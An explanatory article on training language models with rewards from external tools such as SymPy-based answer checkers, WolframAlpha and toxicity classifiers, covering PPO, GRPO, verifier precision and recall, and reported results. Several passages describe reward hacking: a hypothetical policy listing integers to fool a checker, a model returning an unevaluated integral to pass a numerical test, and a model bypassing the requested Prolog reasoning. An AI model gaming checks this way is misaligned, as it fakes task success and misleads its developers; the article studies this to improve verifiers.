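# External tools as reward sources in language model training: mathematics checkers and toxicity classifiers

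## What does it mean to take a training reward from an external tool?

A language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes an output, the output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. For several years the reward came mainly from human judgement, through a second model that imitated people's ratings. The reward can also come from software built for other purposes, such as a mathematics program or a filter for abusive comments.

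WolframAlpha is a web service that answers typed questions by computation. According to WolframAlpha's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it uses its own curated knowledgebase instead of searching the web, and it deals with facts, not opinions. Perspective API is a service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, whose machine learning models score a comment from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to find it toxic. Publishers and platforms use it to moderate discussions, and it will close after 31 December 2026, according to the notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API* page.

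### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its weights. In each round of training, the training code draws a prompt $x$ from a dataset, for instance a request for the integral of $2x$ from 0 to 3. The policy samples an output $y$, typically some working and a final answer. The code passes all or part of this output to the tool and converts the result into a reward $r(x,y)$. For the integral, the reward might be 1 if the final answer is 9 and 0 otherwise. With a toxicity classifier, it might be one minus the toxicity score. The code then updates $\theta$ to make outputs with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely, and repeats the process with the next batch of prompts.

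Reinforcement learning for games or robots involves long sequences of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the standard version for language models is simpler, because it treats the whole output as one action and gives it one reward.

The quantity that training tries to raise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

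The left-hand term is the average reward over prompts and sampled outputs. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. To compute it, we take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the frozen copy's, and average this over the policy's outputs. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Developers include it because a reward covers only part of what they want. For example, checking an integral doesn't test whether the prose around it is still readable.

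For a fixed reward, this objective has an exact solution. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it from older models of human choice. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the original model solves a problem 20% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.5$. The probability of each correct output is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4, before rescaling, and the best policy solves the problem about 65% of the time. Halving $\beta$ raises this to 93%. Because the factor is the same for all correct outputs, a lucky guess with bad working is reinforced as much as a sound solution.

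### Why the tool need not be differentiable

Neural networks ordinarily learn by differentiation: software traces how a small change in each weight would change the final loss, back through every step of the calculation. Nobody can trace a derivative through a web service on another company's servers, and a verdict of right or wrong has no useful derivative anyway. Policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that most of this work uses, avoid the problem. Lambert gives the derivation. Once an output $y$ is on the page, its reward no longer depends on $\theta$; only the probability of producing it does. With the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient of the average reward becomes

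$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

Training differentiates only the policy's log-probability, which the training code computes, and multiplies that gradient by the reward. The tool can therefore be a program in any language or a remote service, as long as it returns a number.

The drawback of this freedom is noise. The multiplier shows that an output did well, but not which word made the difference or what a better output would look like. Estimates from a handful of samples vary widely, and Lambert notes that they vary more when rewards are sparse and most samples score either zero or one. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse the output was than expected. The two algorithms that recur in work on tool rewards differ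 mainly in how they obtain that baseline.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an additional network, the value function, to predict the reward from the text so far, and uses the prediction as a baseline. It also limits how far a single batch can move the policy by clipping the ratio between the new probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) and its probability when the policy sampled it to a band around 1. With a band of 0.2, PPO stops pushing up the probability of a token from a good output once that probability has risen by a fifth.

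GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model, keeps the clipping and drops the value function. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt and judges each against the rest:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the tool accepts two of eight outputs, giving those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. If the tool accepts only one of the eight, that output's advantage rises to about 2.65, which helps if the output is a rare correct solution but reinforces an error if the tool accepted it by mistake. If the tool accepts or rejects all eight, every advantage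 is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the prompt then contributes nothing to learning apart from the KL term.

Dividing by the standard deviation is contested. Lambert explains that it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong, and that a variant called Dr. GRPO therefore removes it, at the risk of learning less from hard problems with a single success. The division also makes the size of the reward irrelevant, so rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

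PPO implementations for language models usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the training loss, according to *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning. Lambert writes that many recent reasoning projects omit the penalty. Nothing in the objective then keeps the policy close to the original model, so the tool's reward has more influence on the trained model.

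### Verifiable rewards and learned rewards

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a family of openly documented models, gave this kind of training its current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They kept the objective above and replaced the learned reward with a verification function:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

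Earlier researchers had trained on answer matching in mathematics alone. Tülu 3 extended the method to other tasks and made it one stage in the training of a general-purpose model. It used PPO on 29,946 prompts. About half were mathematics problems from two public collections, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems), and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a short program can check. Tülu 3 set $\alpha$, the reward for a correct output, to 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. In practice the reward had a third value, −10, for outputs that hit the length limit without finishing.

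The gains were narrow. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, this stage raised the score on MATH from 59.9 to 67.3 and on GSM8K from 94.2 to 95.5, but the score on one coding benchmark fell from 97.2 to 95.9. When Lambert and colleagues lowered $\beta$ in smaller experiments, the policy drifted further from its starting point and usually had a lower average score across all evaluations. They also tried adding a learned reward model's score to the verdict, but the verdict alone did better on GSM8K and the combination was noisier.

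To train a learned reward model, people compare two outputs for the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. Developers then fit a function $r$ so that the probability of preferring output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two scores differ by 1, there is a 73% chance that a person prefers the output with the higher score. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the comparisons don't determine which outputs score zero. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique only once someone sets its value for a reference output. A zero from a verifier, by contrast, means that the output failed the check.

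The learned model has the advantage of covering more tasks, including scoring a poem or a letter of condolence, where nobody can write down a test for correctness. Wu (2025) similarly notes in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, that trained reward models carry over between tasks but need costly preference data and invite overfitting, while rewards taken directly from rules or tools are simpler and usually more stable, but tied to their task.

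A toxicity classifier fits neither description neatly. Like a reward model, it is a network trained on human judgements. But its developers collected those judgements for moderation, on human-written comments, and whoever trains a policy on its scores uses the classifier unchanged. Training on such a score is reinforcement learning from an external tool, but it isn't RLVR because there is no correct answer to verify.

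### Four uses of one tool

The statement that a company "trained a model with WolframAlpha" could describe several procedures, and evidence that the company used one of them is poor evidence that it used another.

Using a tool as a reward source means running the loop described above. The policy learns from both the outputs the tool accepts and those it rejects, and it keeps generating new outputs as it changes.

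A tool can instead filter training data. Developers run it over a stock of texts and train the model to imitate the ones that pass. When the texts are the model's own samples, the procedure is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. DeepSeek used it midway through the training of its R1 model to build a set of about 800,000 examples, as Lambert recounts. Because the discarded outputs aren't used in training, the model never learns directly that a particular one was bad.

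Feedback from a tool while a model is in use does not change the model's weights. The model may call a calculator while answering, or software may generate twenty answers and show the user the one with the best score. Wu separates methods that steer or select outputs during generation from those that revise a finished output. Both kinds help only while the tool is available, whereas a model trained on the tool's reward keeps what it learned after the tool is removed.

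The remaining use is measurement, in which the tool scores finished models so that people can compare them. These scores can mislead when the same tool has already supplied the training reward. Lambert and colleagues judged answers to the MATH training problems with the same logic that their benchmark uses for evaluation. The test problems were separate, which guards against memorised answers but not against a formatting habit that the shared logic happens to favour. Such a habit would raise both the reward and the benchmark score.

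### Computing, comparing and predicting

Tools also differ in what their output is about, and this matters more for trust than the choice between PPO and GRPO.

Some tools compute facts. For example, WolframAlpha can calculate that the integral of $2x$ from 0 to 3 is 9 without anyone having stored the answer. It may fail because it parses the question incorrectly or because the calculation exceeds the time limit for each query.

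Most verifiers in RLVR compare the policy's answer with a reference answer from the dataset. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such a checker doesn't solve the problem itself, so if the reference is wrong, a wrong output that matches it earns the reward. The checker must also recognise the same answer in different notation. A computer algebra system can be used either to solve an equation itself or to test whether two expressions are equal.

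A toxicity classifier predicts people's opinion of a text. Perspective's models score the perceived impact that a comment might have on a conversation, according to the official description that Discourse, a maker of forum software, quotes on its plugin page. A score of 0.8 is therefore a prediction of how people would judge the comment, and when those people disagree, there is no further fact for the classifier to predict.

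Precision and recall describe how often a tool's verdict is wrong. Suppose a checker grades 100 outputs, 50 of which are correct, and accepts 40. Of those 40, 38 are correct. In the other two, the policy hedged with "12 or 15" and the checker picked out the 12. The checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is 38 out of 40, or 95%. Its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts, is 38 out of 50, or 76%, perhaps because it rejected answers such as "1/2" when the reference was "0.5".

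For toxicity classifiers, the meaning of precision and recall depends on the use, because moderators treat flagged text as the positive class, while training treats unflagged text as the positive class. Discourse gives the example of an affectionate sentence with a swear word in it, which Perspective's standard model would flag at the default thresholds. This false alarm lowers precision for a moderator, but it lowers recall when a policy is rewarded for low toxicity scores, because acceptable text goes unrewarded.

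Neither figure captures reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in how the code computes it, without doing the task better. Suppose a checker searches the whole output for the reference answer. A policy that ends every output with the integers from 0 to 100 would earn full reward on many school problems without solving any of them. This requires no intent, because if a list of numbers appears once by chance and earns a reward, the update makes such lists more probable. A precision of 99%, measured on ordinary outputs before training, is therefore weaker assurance than it sounds, since thousands of updates can push the policy towards outputs the checker wrongly accepts.

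## How does a mathematics tool turn an answer into a reward?

Testing in code whether the policy's answer equals the reference answer takes considerable work because the same number can be written in quite different ways. The policy writes prose mixed with typeset formulas, while the dataset stores its answer in whatever form its compilers chose. The usual solution is a rule-based verifier, a program that uses hand-written rules to parse the answers and test whether they are equivalent. The rules often rely on a computer algebra system such as SymPy, a free Python library.

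### From a boxed formula to a number

Suppose a problem asks for the sine of 45 degrees. The dataset stores the reference answer, √2/2, as `\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}` in LaTeX, the standard markup for typesetting mathematics. The policy writes a few lines of working and ends with `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}}`, which is the same number in another form. A typical verifier checks the answer as follows.

1. It extracts the answer. The prompt has told the policy to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame, so the verifier searches for that command and takes whatever stands between its braces. If there is no box, the reward is 0. If there are several, some verifiers take the last one and others reject the output.
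2. It normalises both strings, removing differences that have no mathematical meaning. `\dfrac` and `\frac` print the same fraction at different sizes, so it replaces one with the other. It also deletes spaces, dollar signs, degree symbols and commas between thousands. The answer is now `\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}`.
3. It compares the strings character by character. This settles easy cases, such as 42 against 42, at almost no cost. Here the strings differ, and a verifier that stopped at this point would reject a correct answer.
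4. It parses each string into an expression that the computer algebra system can manipulate. The answer becomes "1 divided by the square root of 2" instead of a row of characters.
5. It subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/√2 by √2 gives √2/2, so the difference is zero and the verifier accepts the answer.
6. If the simplification had not reached zero, the verifier would have evaluated both expressions as decimals and accepted the answer if they agreed within a tolerance, for instance one part in 10,000.

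The code returns 1 as soon as one of these comparisons succeeds and 0 if all of them fail.

Several of these steps involve decisions about what counts as correct. With a tolerance of one part in 10,000, the verifier would accept 0.7071 for √2/2 and reject 0.707, although neither is exact. Some verifiers delete units during normalisation so that "5 metres" matches a reference answer of "5", but this also makes 5 kilometres match 5 metres. Some also accept an answer that is too large or too small by a factor of 100, because one person writes 50% and another 0.5. If the reference answer is 50, the same rule accepts 5,000. Each of these rules accepts more correct answers but also some wrong ones. Accepting an answer when either of two verifiers accepts it has a similar effect, because each corrects some of the other's false rejections but the false acceptances of both remain.

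Developers can get the whole procedure from a software package such as Math-Verify. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Math-Verify extracts the answer, converts it to SymPy's representation and compares it with the reference answer. The documentation page *math rubric* describes a component of a training library that wraps Math-Verify. The component returns 1.0 if the two answers are mathematically equivalent, and 0.0 if they are not or if the check takes longer than five seconds. An answer can therefore score zero because it is wrong, because the parser could not read it or because the check took too long, and training pushes the policy away from the output in all three cases.

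Some developers give a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0. This makes no difference in standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but it doubles every advantage in variants that omit the division.

### Why no program can decide every case

No future version of SymPy could make the simplification step detect every equality. In 1968 Daniel Richardson studied expressions in one variable $x$ built from rational numbers, $\pi$, $\ln 2$, addition, multiplication and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. He proved that no program can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all values of $x$. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so no program can decide equality for every pair of them either.

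A simpler relative of the proof shows why. Take a polynomial $P$ in several variables with whole-number coefficients and form the expression

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)^2+\sin^2(\pi x_1)+\dots+\sin^2(\pi x_n).$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only where every term is zero. The sine terms are zero only when all the variables are whole numbers, and the first term is zero only when those numbers solve $P=0$. A program that could always determine whether such an expression reaches zero could therefore determine whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no program can do this. Richardson's full argument reduces the variables to one and uses the absolute value to turn "reaches zero somewhere" into "is zero everywhere".

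The theorem concerns functions, whereas the answer to a school or competition problem is often a single number. Some procedures can always decide equality for whole numbers, fractions and roots. For constants that combine exponentials, logarithms and $\pi$, the known procedure is certain to finish only if an unproved conjecture in number theory holds. General-purpose simplification applies a large collection of rewriting rules that aren't designed to settle every case. If the rules fail to reduce the difference between two expressions to zero, the expressions may still be equal. Simplification may also run for a very long time, for example when it multiplies out a high power. A timeout keeps one slow answer from holding up a whole training step, but it also causes some correct answers to be rejected.

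A verifier can use numerical sampling to compare expressions that contain variables. It substitutes random values for $x$ and compares the results. If the results differ clearly at even one point, the expressions are not equal. Agreement at every sampled point is only evidence that they are equal, and how strong it is depends on where the points fall. For example, $\sqrt{x^2}$ and $x$ agree at every positive number and differ at every negative one, so a verifier that samples only positive numbers will never detect the difference.

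### Comparing with a reference answer

Besides comparing and computing, mathematics software can check a proposed answer with an operation that is easier than finding the answer. The developer must supply something different for each use, and for comparison that is a correct reference answer to every problem.

The comparison itself takes little time. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models for the chip maker Nvidia, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the verdicts of a verifier built on SymPy. A correct answer earned 1 and an incorrect one 0, with nothing added for format or length. With 64 processes working in parallel, the verifier checked 1,024 answers in about 3.9 seconds. Checking 1,024 programs against their test cases took 552.4 seconds, about 140 times as long, so Chen and colleagues trained on mathematics first and programming afterwards. In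 the first phase of the mathematics training, each step used 128 problems with eight outputs each, or 1,024 answers in total. Checking them took seconds, while generating the outputs used around 80% of the training time.

The mathematics stage raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, from 39.0% to 53.6%, and the larger model's from 50.2% to 67.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so scoring them takes almost no algebra, and the gains are unlikely to come from the verifier's more lenient rules. The stage contained no programming problems, but it also raised the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 37.6% to 44.4%.

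Obtaining good reference answers took more effort than checking a model's answers against them. Many of the problems came from websites through text-recognition software, which had introduced errors into both questions and answers. Chen and colleagues first removed proofs, multiple-choice questions, multi-part questions and questions with long or complicated answers. They then had DeepSeek's R1 model attempt each remaining question up to eight times, and kept the question only if the most common answer matched the reference. About 49,000 problems remained.

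This filtering affects what the policy learns. It removes faulty questions, but also sound ones that R1 could not solve. It can even remove a question that R1 solved every time, if the verifier did not recognise R1's notation. The resulting dataset is skewed towards mathematics that the verifier can mark, so a high acceptance rate on it is weak evidence of how the verifier would handle the problems left out.

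### Checking a result by an easier operation

For some problems, the question itself provides a test of the answer, so no stored answer is needed. Solving $x^3-6x^2+11x-6=0$ takes some ingenuity, but checking $x=3$ only requires substituting it to get $27-54+33-6=0$. Substitution checks only the roots the policy lists, so it can confirm that 3 is a root without detecting that 1 and 2 are missing.

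Indefinite integrals are a natural case because an antiderivative can be hard to find but is routine to differentiate. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained models on integrals that had no stored answers. A language model generated these as progressively easier variants of difficult integrals, so that the policy could start with problems it had some chance of solving. In one set of experiments, about 8% of the variants were practically unsolvable, meaning that a symbolic solver needed more than five seconds for them. These earned no reward, so the policy learned nothing from them, but they still used computing time.

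The textbook check would be to differentiate the proposed antiderivative $F$ and compare the result with the original function $f$. Simonds and Yoshiyama used numerical integration instead, because many problems outside calculus can be checked numerically but have no symbolic solver. Their verifier draws five random points between −10 and 10 and places an interval $[a,b]$ of length 0.1 around each. On every interval it tests whether

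$$F(b)-F(a)\approx\int_a^b f(x)\,dx,$$

where the two sides may differ by at most 1%. Subtracting $F(a)$ from $F(b)$ cancels any constant of integration, so the policy can write "+ C" or leave it out. If a point lies near a place where the function blows up, the code draws another. After two seconds without a result it starts again with new points, and after three retries it marks the answer as unverifiable.

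A test of this kind can accept wrong answers. For $f(x)=x^2$, it would accept $0.333x^3$, which is off by a tenth of a percent. For $f(x)=|x|$, it would usually reject $x^2/2$ because that answer is wrong for negative $x$. But if the test uses five random points, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all of them are positive and the wrong answer passes.

The policy also produced answers that passed the test without solving the problem. In early versions, when asked for the integral of $f$, it could return that same integral, still written with an integral sign. The verifier evaluated this numerically and got the right number. The test checked only the answer's value, although the task also required an answer free of integral signs. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject this and other degenerate forms. The same problem can occur with any tool that can evaluate a restatement of the question;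 for example, a computer algebra system will confirm that the positive root of $x^2=2$ equals "the positive root of $x^2=2$".

With the filters in place, training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on undergraduate integrals from 1% to 82%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 73% on the qualifying examination of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. Simonds and Yoshiyama compared the final examination answers with the official solutions, so that score does not depend on the numerical check used for the reward.

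### Computing the answer

A tool can also do the calculation in the policy's place. In training, the policy usually translates the problem into a formal language, a solver computes the result, and the code compares that result with the reference answer. The reward then depends on whether the policy set up the problem correctly.

Dutta, Pandey and colleagues, in *Frugal LMs Trained to Invoke Symbolic Solvers Achieve Parameter-Efficient Arithmetic Reasoning*, presented an early system of this kind, SyReLM, in 2024. They first fine-tuned a model on example translations of word problems and then trained it further with PPO. They thought that a reward for the final answer alone would be too sparse, so they added up four rewards:

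- $R_1$ is 1 if the policy's program runs and 0 otherwise.
- $R_2$ is $1-|v-v^*|/v^*$, where $v$ is the number of variables in the policy's program and $v^*$ the number in a reference program.
- $R_3$ adds 1 for each arithmetic operator that matches the reference program, subtracts 1 for each missing operator and subtracts 0.5 for each unnecessary one.
- $R_4$ is $1-|y-y^*|/y^*$, where $y$ is the computed answer and $y^*$ the reference answer.

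This gives the policy something to learn from even when its answer is wrong, but it also rewards the policy for resembling one particular solution. Suppose the reference program computes 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. A policy that computes 3 × 6 = 18 gets the right answer but loses 2.5 points on $R_3$, for two missing additions and an unnecessary multiplication. A policy that computes 6 + 6 + 9 = 21 gets the wrong answer but gains 2 points on $R_3$ and 0.83 on $R_4$. Leaving $R_2$ aside, the wrong program scores 3.83 in total and the right one scores −0.5.

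The best-known result is a gain of 30.65 percentage points for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-J solved 9.45% of the problems. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the gain, raising the score to 31.6%, and reinforcement learning with PPO added the last 8.5 points to reach 40.1%. GPT-J could not produce usable Python, so it used a simple parser that Dutta and colleagues had written.

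SymPy served as the solver for a stronger model, Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters. Here PPO contributed more than fine-tuning, the reverse of the earlier result. Fine-tuning raised the score from 37.5% to 42.5%, and PPO then raised it to 56.65%. When Dutta and colleagues removed $R_4$, the only reward that used the solver's numerical result, Vicuna's score fell to 31.08%, lower than before PPO. This suggests that the rewards for resemblance were harmful without the reward for the answer.

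Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, used Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and an engine derives what follows from them. They chose it because they wanted reasoning that people could audit, and a Prolog program can set out every rule that leads to its conclusion. They began by running a set of existing Prolog solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and comparing the results with the dataset's answers. The two disagreed on 15 problems, and GSM8K's answer was wrong in 14 of them. A tool that computes answers can therefore find mistakes in the reference answers, unlike a tool that only compares a model's answers with them.

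They then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 1,750 of the problems, using GRPO. In the simplest version, the model earned reward for a program that produced the correct number, for Prolog syntax, and for the requested layout. The most accurate configuration solved 89.87% of 375 validation problems, but only 1.60% of its programs had a valid structure, meaning at least one rule of their own and one arithmetic constraint. The model worked through the problem in ordinary language and left only the last calculation to Prolog. When the same model was instead trained to imitate existing programs, its best accuracy was 79.20%, and 49.60% of the programs in that setting had a valid structure.

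Mellgren and colleagues call the first outcome reward hacking. The term fits if the task was to reason in Prolog, but if the task was to solve word problems, the model did well and the reward did not measure where the reasoning took place.

They next added rewards for structure and for similarity to a reference program, with a penalty for writing the answer directly into the code, and concluded that making programs auditable lowers accuracy. The size of the drop depended heavily on the prompt. With the prompt behind the 89.87% result and a single attempt at each problem, the richer reward lowered accuracy from 85.33% to 64.27%. With another prompt, which asked the model to review its reasoning before writing code, accuracy fell only from 74.40% to 72.00%, while the share of valid programs rose from 0.80% to 76.27%. When the model could try up to 20 times, stopping at the first program that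 returned any number, the second prompt and the richer reward gave 91.47% valid programs and 87.73% accuracy, compared with 88.53% accuracy under the simple reward, a difference of three problems in 375. On this evidence, a developer can get readable programs with little loss of accuracy, provided that the reward measures both.

### Where WolframAlpha fits

In SyReLM and the Prolog experiments, the policy translates the question into a formal language. WolframAlpha does the translation itself. According to Wolfram's *Tools for AIs*, its language-understanding system accepts plain English and imprecise mathematical expressions and turns names, quantities and dates into objects in the Wolfram Language, the company's programming language. WolframAlpha then computes the result, using the company's knowledgebase when the question requires facts, and returns a sentence, a short fact, a plot or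 a worked explanation.

An exact calculation is of no use if this translation goes wrong. Take the request "integrate 1/2x from 1 to 2". The answer is 3/4 if the writer meant half of $x$, but $(\ln 2)/2$, about 0.35, if the writer meant one divided by $2x$. Software that picks the wrong reading will still calculate correctly, and nothing in the result will show the mistake. A training loop would then compare every output to the same wrong answer, so correct answers would earn no reward and the policy would learn to repeat the misreading.

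Sending Wolfram Language code instead of English avoids this ambiguity. However, Wolfram has tuned its code service for language models to recognise common coding errors and to correct them or suggest improvements. This helps someone who wants an answer, but if a developer used the service to reward a policy for writing code, a silent correction could give full reward to a program that does not work as written.

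Wolfram offers its technology to AI developers for several purposes, but its page does not list supplying rewards as one of them. Its services answer a model's queries while the model is in use. Dutta and colleagues describe ChatGPT using the WolframAlpha plugin in this way. ChatGPT writes a query, collects the output and passes it on or builds on it. Wolfram also offers training data, including hundreds of thousands of annotated code examples and millions of English questions translated into the Wolfram Language, as well as a set of indefinite integrals for testing models.

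The training runs described above took their rewards from SymPy, SWI-Prolog, numerical integration and a small custom parser, all of which a developer can run on the machines that do the training. Running them locally is attractive because a run of a thousand steps, with 1,024 answers per step, needs about a million checks. A remote service would add network delay to each check and make the run depend on the provider's limits and terms of use.

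Using WolframAlpha before training begins could avoid most of this. A dataset the size of Chen and colleagues' would need about 49,000 queries, one for each problem, however long training lasted. People could remove the results where WolframAlpha had misread the question and store the rest as reference answers. During training, a local verifier could then compare the model's answers with these.

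## How often do answer checkers err, and what do the errors do to training?

Rule-based verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer to a school or competition problem, but they reject many correct ones. Researchers have tested verifiers on answers they already knew to be right or wrong, and by training models with the verifiers' outputs as rewards. A verifier that does well on the known answers can still do badly when used in training.

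### Error rates on fixed sets of answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested verifiers on 8,000 model answers. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training collections (MATH, DeepScaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1) and collected two answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o model labelled whether each answer was equivalent to the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 examples. The labels record only whether an answer matches the reference, so they can't be used to detect cases where the reference itself is wrong.

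The table gives the recall of three rule-based verifiers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the stronger models in the comparison. The VERL verifier mainly compares strings, while the Qwen-Math verifier and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also parse LaTeX. The last column comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of general science questions.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
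|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics collections. Average recall was 86% for the VERL verifier, the figure Huang and colleagues emphasise, and 92% and 93% for the other two. Parsing the formulas therefore recovers about half of the correct answers that string matching rejects.

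Avoiding some of the remaining errors requires knowledge of the question. For example, 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, and 3 hours is the same time as 180 minutes, but the rules treat each pair as different expressions. Other errors are purely algebraic. One problem asked for the number of points where the diagonals of a polygon with $n$ sides cross inside it. The verifier rejected the model's answer, $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$, even though it equals the reference answer, the binomial coefficient $C_n^4$.

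Recall was lower on answers from stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 for the two reasoning models tested and was higher for the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to complex problems that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules handle badly.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. A verifier with a recall of 86% can have an error rate this high among its rejections. Suppose the policy solves 80% of its problems and the verifier accepts 86% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier rejects about 11 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. If the policy improves until it solves 95%, that share rises to 73% with no change in recall. A rejection therefore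 becomes weaker evidence that an answer is wrong as the policy improves.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested checkers without needing labels. She rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently, so every rejection was certain to be an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are supposed to handle. Math-Verify had the two lowest results, 79.9% in its default setting and 53.8% when restricted to plain expressions, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. In the default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, which a few lines of code could fix. Xin notes that models don't produce these variants equally often, so her percentages are not error rates in training. They do show that readers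 need to know more than the name of the software package to understand how a developer marked the answers.

Xin also found that one checker always accepted certain wrong answers. It used SymPy with a tolerance of one part in 10,000, like the example in the previous section. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was below 10,000, but accepted all of them from 10,000 upwards, where an error of one is within the tolerance. AIME answers stop at 999, so a developer who tested this checker on AIME would never see the fault.

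### Random errors weaken the signal

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a problem correctly, $r$ the verifier's recall, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 with probability $r$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\,r+(1-p)\,f=f+p\,(r-f).$$

The first term, $f$, is the same whatever the policy does, and the baseline in the training algorithm removes it. The second grows with $p$, but at a rate of $r-f$ instead of 1. With a recall of 0.86 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, a gain in accuracy raises the expected reward 85% as much as it would with a perfect checker. As long as $r$ is larger than $f$, the policy can still raise its reward only by answering more problems correctly. If $r$ equals $f$, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if $f$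 is larger, training makes the policy worse.

This derivation assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error can depend on whether the answer is correct but on nothing else about the output. Even random errors distort the training signal for individual outputs. Suppose the policy writes eight outputs for a problem, four of them correct, and training uses GRPO. With a perfect verifier, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct output has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.

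If the verifier rejects one of the four correct outputs, the mean reward falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.48. The three accepted outputs each have an advantage of about 1.29, and the five rejected ones each have −0.77. The update therefore penalizes the rejected correct output, including every sound step of its working, as much as each wrong one. The four correct outputs still have a higher average advantage than the wrong ones, 0.77 compared with −0.77, but the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.55. If errors fall on different kinds of output, their effects average out and the policy still learns the right thing, but more slowly.

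Training experiments largely support this. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, which makes $r$ 0.6 and $f$ 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.85% when no verdicts were reversed. It learned nothing when 50% were reversed, which makes $r-f$ zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $r-f$ was still 0.4. The formula gives the average direction of the updates, and the extra variation around that average may make training fail for some models.

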